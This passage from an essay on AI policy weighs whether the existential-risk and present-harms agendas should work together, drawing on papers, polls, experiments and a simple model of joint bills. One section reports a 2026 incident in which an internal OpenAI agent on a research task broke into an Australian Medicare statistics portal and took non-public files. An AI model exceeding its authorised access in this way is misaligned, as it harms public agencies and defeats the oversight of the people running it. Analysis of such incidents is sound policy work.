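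Accountability tools also suit some harms better than others. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, name insurance, liability law and direct government intervention as the main ways societies have dealt with risk. Insurance and liability work best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to price them and victims to sue. They would do little about extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or sue, so the long-term agenda depends more on rules that apply before a company deploys a system. Common causes are therefore a good reason for both agendas to demand more disclosure and outside scrutiny together, but a weaker reason to want the same detailed rules.

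### Continuity

Critch and Krueger give a cautious version of the claim that present problems grow into larger ones, saying that this could happen but not predicting that it will. Writing in June 2020, they judged the AI systems of the time too limited to pose an existential risk, but thought two kinds of present problem could become relevant to human survival. The first is safety, such as the danger self-driving cars pose to individual people. Solutions to such problems might also work for more powerful systems. The second is fairness, accountability and transparency. These problems often involve no physical danger today, but if AI gains much more influence over the world, ethical failures in how people govern it could become matters of existential safety. Critch and Krueger compare this to human institutions, which can endanger the public when people run them without ethics or good judgement.

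They also warn that a safety technique may work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones, giving its users a false sense of security. Suppose a company trains a model by asking people to rate its answers. This can work while the raters are able to spot mistakes. If the model later writes programs too complex for them to check, they may miss its mistakes and keep rating it highly. The company would then be in more danger than one that knew it had no working method. Methods may therefore fail to carry over even if the problems are continuous, so a joint project on today's systems helps the long-term agenda only if someone checks whether its methods work on later ones. Critch and Krueger regard that question as an important source of research problems.

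Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a bolder claim, which is that existential catastrophe could result from the very harms that the present-focused agenda already works on. She calls the usual picture "decisive" risk: a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. The standard example is an AI told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to make more of them. She contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, which builds up in steps:

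1. Many different AI systems, none of them superintelligent, cause separate and limited disruptions in areas such as jobs, elections and computer security.
2. The disruptions spread between connected parts of society and make one another worse.
3. Society gradually loses its ability to absorb shocks and correct its mistakes.
4. A shock that it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

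Some critics of extinction talk already hold a similar view. Sætra and Danaher quote Ryan Calo, who responded to the 2023 extinction statement by saying that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating inequality, the decline of reliable information and the exploitation of natural resources.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the steps with a thought experiment set in 2040, using figures she made up for it. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust what they read or see, and governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

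The two paths are also less distinct in the story than in the definitions. A simultaneous attack on power grids on three continents is an abrupt, large-scale event that would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The earlier erosion has to explain why the world can't recover, and this step has the least evidence behind it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a regional health crisis quickly became a global one. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that a global shock would be irreversible, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

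Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises another objection to both Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. He argues that both include only feedback that makes the risk worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because real people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it.

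Jedlička slightly overstates his case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and says society's ability to correct itself shrinks as damage builds up. But she doesn't show how fast it shrinks, and her conclusion depends on that. If Jedlička is right, accumulative catastrophe is less likely than she suggests, partly because unions, courts and campaigners would resist the harms as they appeared. Many of those people belong to the present-focused agenda, so anyone who fears accumulative catastrophe has a reason to support them, even without estimating how likely it is. Even with such resistance, Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

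People can resist a harm only if they notice it, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why they might not notice harms that build up gradually. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but a user who slowly loses confidence in their own judgement leaves no such record. If a user becomes more isolated over months of talking to an assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. An average across all users can also hide a group that is doing badly. Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to follow users over time instead of grading single answers. They don't claim that repeated use is harmful, and they cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Their paper makes it plausible that limited harms build up unseen, but it offers no evidence that those harms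 would end in collapse.

Kasirzadeh also grants that not all social risks have existential implications. An unfair loan decision can do lasting damage to one family without making civilisation more fragile. Continuity therefore gives people on the long-term side a reason to help with some present problems, such as manipulation, insecure systems and mass job loss, but they would need a different reason to help with the rest.

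### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

A 2026 incident in Australia provides a partial test of the continuity argument. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files.

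The evidence so far doesn't show that the incident breached patients' privacy. OpenAI said its review found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. This is the company's own account, but BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patient records.

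Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian data breaches, including one at the health insurer Medibank in 2022 that exposed the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers. A privacy campaigner would reasonably consider the Medibank breach far worse. Someone working on AI control might worry more about the Medicare incident, because an OpenAI agent given a research task went beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI told reporters that its models "took actions we did not intend".

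The case shows that an AI system can exceed its authorised scope during a mundane task, and that this can affect a public agency today. Critics therefore can't dismiss this kind of failure as speculative. The same behaviour on a portal that held patient records could have been a serious privacy breach, so preventing it serves both agendas.

But one incident can't show that a problem is growing. To show that, researchers would have to measure how often agents exceed their limits, and how much damage they do, as the agents become more capable. Researchers also can't tell from this incident whether a fix that restrains this agent would restrain a stronger one, which is the question behind Critch and Krueger's warning. And the incident is weak evidence about the products the public uses, because the agent lacked the usual safeguards.

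The incident arguably better illustrates weak accountability. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. If the portal had held personal records, both the people in them and officials who track dangerous behaviour by AI systems would have had an interest in hearing sooner.

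### Learning from present systems

Australia's response shows how arrangements made for older problems can help with a new one. OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs about security flaws. Staff found the email in a daily check about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw five days after it arrived, but the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. The government has since set up a taskforce, and Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

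Baum argued in 2018 that rules about present problems are easier to pass because policymakers care mostly about those problems. Lawyers and officials would learn how AI works by writing and enforcing those rules, and the government would come to need technically trained staff. If more dangerous systems arrived later, the government would already have people, procedures and legal powers it could adapt. Baum pointed to legal scholars who had begun to study the technical details of AI because of present-day questions, and to fellowships that place scientists and engineers in the American government. He admitted that high private-sector salaries make it hard to recruit such people permanently.

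All this depends on the experience carrying over, and a common worry is that policy can't keep up with technology. Baum replies by citing the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who suggests phrasing policy in general terms. Baum's example is a rule to choose whichever AI design is more beneficial to society. Such a rule would still apply after almost any change in technology, but a court could hardly enforce it, especially when supporters of the two agendas disagree about what is beneficial. Baum's other suggestion, to set up lasting institutions, is more promising. Legislators can give a regulator broad power to inspect AI systems, and the regulator can then update its tests without a new law.

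An existing law can also be a poor fit for some AI risks. Sætra and Danaher observed that the draft of the European Union's AI Act linked the seriousness of a risk to the area in which a system is used. This makes sense for AI that controls a water supply, but they thought it insufficient for understanding every risk from AI. For example, it could miss the risk from the Medicare agent, because research on public spending doesn't look like a dangerous use. But because the bill already existed, legislators could add separate duties for general-purpose models to it, and the final Act includes them.

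How much experience carries over also depends on which kind of existential risk people want to prevent. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. Officials who have spent years auditing hiring software or medical AI would be well prepared for that. For decisive risk, she proposes centralised controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and coordinated emergency response. Auditing experience is much poorer preparation for that work. Critch and Krueger's warning about false security could apply to institutions as well as techniques, since a government with a competent bias regulator may wrongly assume that it is ready for both kinds of risk.

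### Measures that pay off on either view

People can also support a measure without knowing whether uncontrollable AI is coming or how much weight future generations deserve, if the measure does good either way. Baum says the factions don't need to debate in such cases, because "either position yields the same prescriptions". He was writing about two groups that disagree, but his reasoning also applies to a funder or legislator who is unsure which group is right.

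One of Baum's examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on avoiding unintended harm from AI systems. The paper discusses near-term systems, but Amodei said in an interview that the problems mattered for long-term AI too, and that people from both factions had praised the paper. Another example is a norm among AI researchers of caring about how their work affects society. If the norm lasts, researchers will apply it to today's systems and to much more advanced ones when those arrive. Baum thinks it could last, as norms against slavery and racism have.

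He also expects some researchers who start with present harms to become interested in future generations, and he thinks this growth in the long-term camp would benefit both sides. Critics of the long-term agenda may disagree, because the argument suggests that long-term advocates value work on present harms partly as a way to recruit people. Those advocates would be more trustworthy partners if they supported a joint measure for its present benefits as well.

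The main weakness of the co-benefit argument is that a measure can be good on both views without being the best on either. A research project designed to serve both agendas may achieve less than two specialised ones with the same total budget. For legislation, the comparison also depends on what each side gives up for a joint bill and how likely the bill is to pass. Co-benefits are a good reason to look for overlap and to act on it when doing so requires little sacrifice, but they don't justify giving up work that serves only one agenda.

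Whether moral uncertainty favours shared measures depends on how a funder handles it. Suppose a funder thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that longtermism is right, and multiplies this by the enormous number of future lives that might be at stake. Long-term effects will then dominate the calculation, and present benefits will hardly influence the choice of measure. If the funder instead divides the budget between longtermism and the present-focused view according to how plausible each seems, present benefits matter more, and a measure that both views support could draw on both parts of the budget.

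### Ending the dispute through risk management

Sætra and Danaher think both sides could use ordinary risk management methods to discuss their priorities. Organisations already plan for unlikely disasters and everyday accidents at the same time. For each risk, they assess how large the event would be, how much it would affect them, how likely it is, and how much more they could do to control it. In a tentative chart, Sætra and Danaher rate human extinction from runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in overall impact. They then apply the principles of proportionality, which means that the effort spent on a risk should match its level, and alignment, which means that the responses to different risks should fit together.

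They compare this to a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business can survive in the long run. A well-run company would prevent spills while preparing to change how it operates. This view especially supports the common-cause and co-benefit arguments, because people who must coordinate their responses will look for measures that reduce several risks at once. It also lets opponents of extinction talk object that others have given extinction too much weight. The two sides might then agree to acknowledge the risk but tolerate it for now, or find that attention is less scarce than they thought.

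The chart can't settle the two sides' disagreement about how likely extinction is. The comparison with a company is also too optimistic, because a board can overrule both executives and set a budget, while no equivalent body decides how much the world spends on each AI risk. Even so, if both sides filled in the chart, they would at least learn whether they disagreed about probability, severity or what anyone can do.

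Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse joint work. Some scholars think that choosing which risks to assess is a political act, and that discussing extinction at all gives credibility to futures they don't want. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link longtermism to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher see a slim chance that such critics would still accept a truce on a few demands, such as audits of algorithms or bans on military AI. This would be the kind of incompletely theorized agreement that *Bridging the gap* recommends.

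## The arguments against combining them

People on both sides have reasons to keep the agendas apart. Those focused on the long term worry mostly about wasted effort, while present-focused critics worry more about who their partners would be and who would profit. Both suspect that joint demands would be vague or dishonest. Most of these objections would stand even if the agendas didn't compete for attention and their remedies never conflicted.

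### Unequal stakes

If AI could kill everyone, dividing effort evenly between that danger and unfair loan decisions seems a serious mistake. The philosopher Huw Price, who opposes separating the agendas, states this argument's premise in *Big bang, low bar* (2024): the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species.

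A standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone who imagines a big enough disaster can demand almost any sacrifice. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But critics dispute those estimates, so his reply will satisfy only people who already find the estimates credible.

Even if the estimates are right, they don't by themselves show that the agendas should separate, because they measure how large each problem is, not how much the next million dollars would reduce it. If one problem is a thousand times worse than another, but the money would solve a ten thousand times larger share of the smaller one, spending it on the smaller one does more good. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan compares this to an orchard, where it makes more sense to pick the easy apples from many trees than to strip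 the tree that has the most. Brennan says this is why large funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, support charities for both people alive now and future people.

The stakes argument is strong against projects in which the few people who understand dangerous AI systems would spend most of their time on something else. It is much weaker against supporting another group's amendment, which may take an afternoon.

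### Other advocates and short timelines

A related argument is that present problems already have advocates. Unions campaign on jobs, parents on children's safety, and local residents on data centres, whereas few people work on loss of control over AI. An extra person should therefore do more good by working on the long-term agenda.

Having many sympathisers doesn't mean having money or influence, though. Bristow and colleagues report that many people who raised the alarm about algorithmic harms struggled to get funding, and that some suffered professionally for speaking out. Their opponents are also well funded. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy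 group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's power unless it allies with other constituencies. On his view, the existence of other advocates is a reason for long-term campaigners to work with them. The article also cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, which suggests that long-term campaigners need such allies more than the allies need them.

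Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may still feel that there is no time to work on hiring law. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 so that the world can prepare. But that delay would require governments to act against some of their most valuable companies, which a small group of experts is unlikely to achieve alone. Short timelines are a reason to avoid slow joint work, such as building a shared academic field, but they may also be a reason to join a campaign that already has members and a bill.

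### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

Some present-focused critics object to the long-term agenda's intellectual origins. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping movements whose members variously hope to enhance human beings, settle space, create superhuman intelligence, reason better, or do the most good for present and distant generations. According to the summary of their paper in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, which harms marginalised groups and centralises power while using the language of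 "safety" to evade accountability.

Brennan replies that people often hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, an effective altruist may fear advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Gebru and Torres also apply the label to people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths that AI could prevent. Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, and so agrees with Yudkowsky on this more than Andreessen does.

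Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", but one of Brennan's own examples undercuts this. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan writes that, at that figure, most people should perhaps worry about the climate a bit more than they do, but a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Both start from the same estimate, so their difference over policy must come from the philosophy.

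Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, a distinction they take from Rawls. The concept is the general aim of keeping AI from doing serious harm. A conception might add that humanity ought to build AGI and spread through space, and someone can reject that addition while still supporting the general aim. They also note that even critics of the TESCREAL ideologies admit they don't know how many AI developers endorse them.

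Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. According to their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety. Many people on the long-term side would agree, and would also conclude that companies shouldn't be building AGI yet.

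The eugenics charge gives a present-focused organisation reason to ask what a possible partner ultimately wants. Someone who hopes to build AGI once it is safe and someone who never wants it built can both support an audit law, but they would probably disagree over a law that lets development resume after the audit. The charge can't show that the danger is unreal, because a false or ugly theory may still lead someone to a true warning.

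### Who profits from talk of extinction

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial objected that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) goes further and claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It says their warnings encourage people to adopt AI and have narrowed the policy debate to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. Bristow and colleagues list further benefits to companies: an apparently world-changing product helps with recruitment, burdensome rules can protect large firms from smaller rivals, and a company that discusses future machines with regulators may avoid questions about copyright and surveillance.

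The charge has some historical support. Transformer reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book meant as a warning, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. It also quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, as saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

But parts of the industry dislike these warnings. Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risks "propaganda". *The Devil You Know*, by the policy commentator Anton Leicht, observes that the technology industry's political right treats AI safety advocates as its primary target, even though they are among its most pro-technology opponents. This hostility would be odd if the warnings only served the industry. The warnings may well have helped companies raise money early on, then become a nuisance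 once legislators began to act on them. AI Now doesn't measure how much investment or lenient regulation the warnings have produced, so its claim that they did as much as anything else is an assertion.

Even if the charge is correct, long-term campaigners could address it. Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI ethics would welcome cooperation if the other side acknowledged that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Long-term campaigners could acknowledge this benefit without giving up any of their beliefs. A joint bill could also place duties on a company's existing products, so that the company can't satisfy legislators by promising to be careful with future ones.

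### Borrowed legitimacy

People already harmed by AI also have reason to worry that their partners may use their stories to win votes and then drop their demands. Some long-term campaigners describe their strategy in terms that are unlikely to ease this worry. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that his main concern is existential risk but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht praises Encode, a group that combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material, and says that narrow groups of this kind can give AI safety "cloud cover and political muscle", a role to which a parents' organisation might reasonably object.

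The people most affected also tend to have no part in deciding strategy. Transformer reports that the people least represented in the AI safety community include first-generation graduates looking for work, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people who make AI safety videos, said that if "brown people don't have a voice", a solution can't benefit him.

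McCoy replies that organisers should put the most affected people at the centre because they will fight hardest. That also gives them bargaining power. A group that brings voters to a campaign can insist that its clause stay in the bill and that its partners publicly oppose the bill if legislators remove it. Long-term organisations can offer money and expert testimony in return. These terms only matter if the group can leave the coalition, and a small charity that depends on its partner's grant probably can't. The fear of exploitation is therefore strongest where one side pays for the coalition.

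### Vague demands and lost variety

Leicht's main objection is that a broad movement can't ask for the right things. Researchers still know little about which policies would make advanced AI safe, and the answer changes with the technology. He says that if a movement had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a fixed threshold of training computation, its demands would be unworkable today. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. A fall in extinction risk isn't visible in the same way, so leaders would struggle to explain why the demands had changed. Legislators could then answer a general demand for regulation with laws that do nothing about dangerous systems. More popular causes, such as bias, the environment or hostility to technology companies, could meanwhile take over the movement.

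He compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy but could not transfer their support to another issue. The climate movement is a more hopeful example. Its members quarrel but agree on slowing and reversing global warming, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, which finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting against a data centre, and researchers who write about superintelligence.

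Leicht's argument works better against a mass movement than against joint work as such. Two organisations can draft an audit clause together without sharing a long-term goal. McCoy also points out that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. Staying out of coalitions doesn't protect experts from vague laws if none of the groups taking part wants precise ones.

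Technical researchers make a similar complaint about AI ethics, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but are too vague for an engineer to know what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument." Some slogans are that vague, but a rule that compares rejection rates between groups of applicants is more specific than most proposals for controlling superintelligence.

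Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have some data relevant to dilution. Among the 163 papers that either engaged substantively with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns, 42% to 50%, depending on the type of paper, addressed discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk, compared with 35% of the disengaged papers. But 18% to 25% worked on fairness methods, compared with 30% of the disengaged papers. This is only a hint that joint work may produce more discussion of discrimination and fewer methods for reducing it, because the individual differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and some of these papers attack the other field instead of cooperating with it.

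Research communities may also benefit from staying independent, since two groups with different assumptions can make different mistakes and catch each other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite safety researchers who found that a method for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead pick up features such as negation. They also cite ethics researchers who argue that tests of a model can't measure its effect on people's beliefs and behaviour. Both groups questioned what AI tests prove but found different faults, and a single community with one set of standards might have missed one of them. But this advantage depends on people reading both literatures, and few papers suggest that they do. It is also not a reason to keep political campaigns separate, since researchers can sign the same letter and still use different methods.

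### Campaigning on someone else's worry

Some people on the long-term side avoid joint campaigns because they think joining would require dishonesty. Andy Masley, a writer who fears advanced AI and also disputes popular claims about data centres' environmental impact, says many people ask him why he doesn't go along with the misconceptions for the sake of AI safety. He thinks the backlash against data centres could at best prompt more people to think seriously about AI, but doubts that it would be useful for safety on its own.

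Masley would be dishonest if he repeated a claim about energy use that he believes is false, but he could honestly support a law that makes data centres publish their energy use and say that he supports it because he wants AI companies to disclose more in general. People can also campaign sincerely on a harm they don't rank first, just as a doctor who thinks heart disease is the most important problem in medicine can still support a speed limit outside a school.

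Partners need to know when the support will end. Sherman says openly that extinction is his main concern, so a union can guess which clauses he would trade away. A campaigner who hides that concern denies the union this information and risks discrediting them both later. Leicht writes that senior officials in the American administration already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss input they can link to the field's major funders. Stating one's reasons openly, as critical bridging requires, is therefore also the safer tactic.

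### Division of labour

If joint work wastes effort and blurs demands, each side could instead do its own work well. A fairness group would write the hiring rule and a safety group the testing rule, and neither would have to fake expertise or enthusiasm. Leicht proposes a political version in which many narrow organisations each speak for one constituency, such as workers or artists. Bristow and colleagues suggest institutions could assign different concerns to different teams or government departments.

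Researchers already divide the labour, since most papers and co-authorships stay within one field. This works badly for some problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention a proof that a learning method that is both robust and private is harder to build than one with either property alone. If one team solved robustness and another solved privacy, an engineer might still be unable to combine their methods. Among papers where the two fields meet, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found only six on the collective safety of many AI systems, for instance when agents built from the same components all fail in the same way.

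Price argues that limited money and time favour a joint approach because specialisation can be inefficient. He gives no example, and specialists are often more efficient than generalists, but the robustness and privacy case would support him. Division of labour makes most sense when two groups can finish their tasks without affecting each other. That is true of much research but less true of legislation, because a legislature may have time to pass only one AI law in a session. An organisation may then have to choose between its own bill and a joint one.

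### An illustration: one bill or a joint bill

Suppose, for illustration, that a bill for one agenda alone passes with probability 0.20 and a joint bill with probability 0.35. If the separate bill would deliver everything the agenda wants from it, counted as 1, and the joint bill a fraction *f* of that, their expected values are 0.20 and 0.35 × *f*. The joint bill is the better choice only if *f* exceeds 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. Its expected value is 0.245 for an organisation that would keep 70% of its demands and 0.175 for one that would keep half, so only the first should join.

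The threshold changes a good deal with the probabilities:

| Situation | Own bill passes | Joint bill passes | Joint bill pays if *f* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Joining forces adds little support | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Joining forces adds a lot of support | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Own bill is fairly popular | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Own bill has almost no chance | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

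If the joint bill is less likely to pass than the separate one, perhaps because both sides' opponents oppose it, the threshold exceeds 1 and joining is never worthwhile.

One side can also gain from a joint bill while the other loses. Suppose a children's safety group has a bill with a 0.30 chance of passing, and a group worried about catastrophic risk has one with a 0.05 chance. Their joint bill has a 0.35 chance and would deliver 80% of what the children's group wants and 40% of what the other group wants. The catastrophic-risk group's expected gain rises from 0.05 to 0.14, while the children's group's falls from 0.30 to 0.28. This is the kind of outcome people fear when they worry about borrowed legitimacy. If the joint bill instead delivered 90% of what the children's group wants, that group's expected gain would be 0.315 and both groups would benefit, so the more popular partner has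 good reason to insist on a larger share.

In the original example, if both agendas have a 0.20 chance alone, each needs an *f* above 0.57, so the two fractions must add up to more than 1.14. If every clause served only one agenda and the joint bill were no longer than one full bill, the fractions could total at most 1, and at least one side would lose. Both can gain only if some clauses serve both agendas or the joint bill is longer. *f* must also measure effect, not length. A testing bill that loses only the sentence allowing a regulator to block a dangerous model keeps nearly all its text but perhaps very little of its value.

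The model leaves out later bills, and including them can reverse the answer. If an organisation's first bill fails, it may be able to try the other with the same chances as before. With *f* at 0.7, starting with the joint bill is then worth 0.245 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.375, and starting with its own bill is worth 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.245 = 0.396. Under these assumptions, starting with its own bill is better whenever *f* is below 1. Someone who expects only one chance before dangerous systems arrive can't follow that plan, so short timelines may favour the joint bill. Passing a weak joint law could also make a stronger one easier or harder to pass later.

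The model also assumes that the government would enforce both laws equally well. If it enforced the separate law with probability 0.5 and the joint law with probability 0.8, because more organisations were watching, the original threshold would fall from 0.57 to 0.36. Trust is harder to quantify. A group that abandons its partner's clause in the last week of negotiations may get more of what it wants from that bill, but then find that nobody will work with it on the next one.

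## Whether attention to one agenda crowds out the other

In 2016, Kate Crawford called fear of superintelligence a distraction, a claim that evidence could support or refute. Researchers have since tested a narrow version of it, the distraction hypothesis, which says that talk of existential risk from AI lowers concern about AI's immediate harms. Crowding out is broader and occurs when one agenda takes attention, money, staff or political time that the other would otherwise have had. This is hard to check because it depends on where those resources would have gone instead. If a campaign about extinction raises $10 million from donors who would otherwise have bought malaria nets, it has taken no money from people who work on biased hiring.

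### What would have to be scarce

McGill University computer scientist Blake Richards and three co-authors give a general reason in Noema to expect crowding out. Governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can't study every risk, and funders have to choose priorities. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Richards and his co-authors compare AI extinction with an asteroid strike, which could also wipe out humanity. Governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because one is unlikely and the money would have to come from more pressing problems such as climate change.

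Limited resources alone don't show that the two AI agendas take them from each other. That needs a further assumption for each resource:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction must become less worried about present harms, or less willing to act on them.
- Political time: lawmakers must have a fairly fixed amount of time for AI, so that a bill on dangerous models displaces a bill on hiring software instead of one on farm subsidies.
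- Money: the agendas must share donors, or one must persuade the other's donors to switch.
- Staff: the people who join one agenda must be people who would otherwise have joined the other.

Any of these assumptions could be false, because worry about one danger from AI may increase people's attention to AI in general. Richards and his co-authors accept that talk of rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, but they worry that such an emotive subject may backfire.

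They also write that prioritizing existential risk may hinder work on known harms, but that "The converse is not true." One of their reasons is that an unlimited imagined loss can outweigh any real one in a cost-benefit calculation. Another is that rules written for hypothetical systems may not suit present ones. For example, if researchers had to answer questionnaires about how their work might add to existential risk, they might pay less attention to whether their models reinforce social biases. But a questionnaire that asked only about bias would likewise leave out loss of control, so if attention is limited, either agenda can crowd out the other.

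Whether crowding out is a loss depends on the size of the extinction risk. If the risk is one in ten, moving some effort away from smaller problems may be justified. If it is negligible, attention to it is wasted even when no other problem loses attention as a result. Evidence about crowding out can therefore show how much the agendas compete, but not which should take priority.

### Three experiments on public concern

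In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording their predictions before collecting the data so that they could not quietly choose new ones afterwards.

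Hoes and Gilardi had three groups read five headlines each, with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the topic would differ between groups but the writing style would not.

Participants in the first study rated, from 1 to 5, how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each problem was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, both on a scale from 1 to 10. In the third study, they asked all three questions, using both scales for the capability question.

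The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines in points on the scale. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
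| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimated effects on worry about immediate harms were also positive, though only the one from the first study was statistically significant after adjustment. Participants in the third study rated immediate risks well above existential risks for capability and likelihood, and about equal for impact.

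The exception is the second study, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a drop, and the result narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. It did not replicate in the third study, where the estimate was slightly positive. Calculations from that study's published p-value suggest that an average drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

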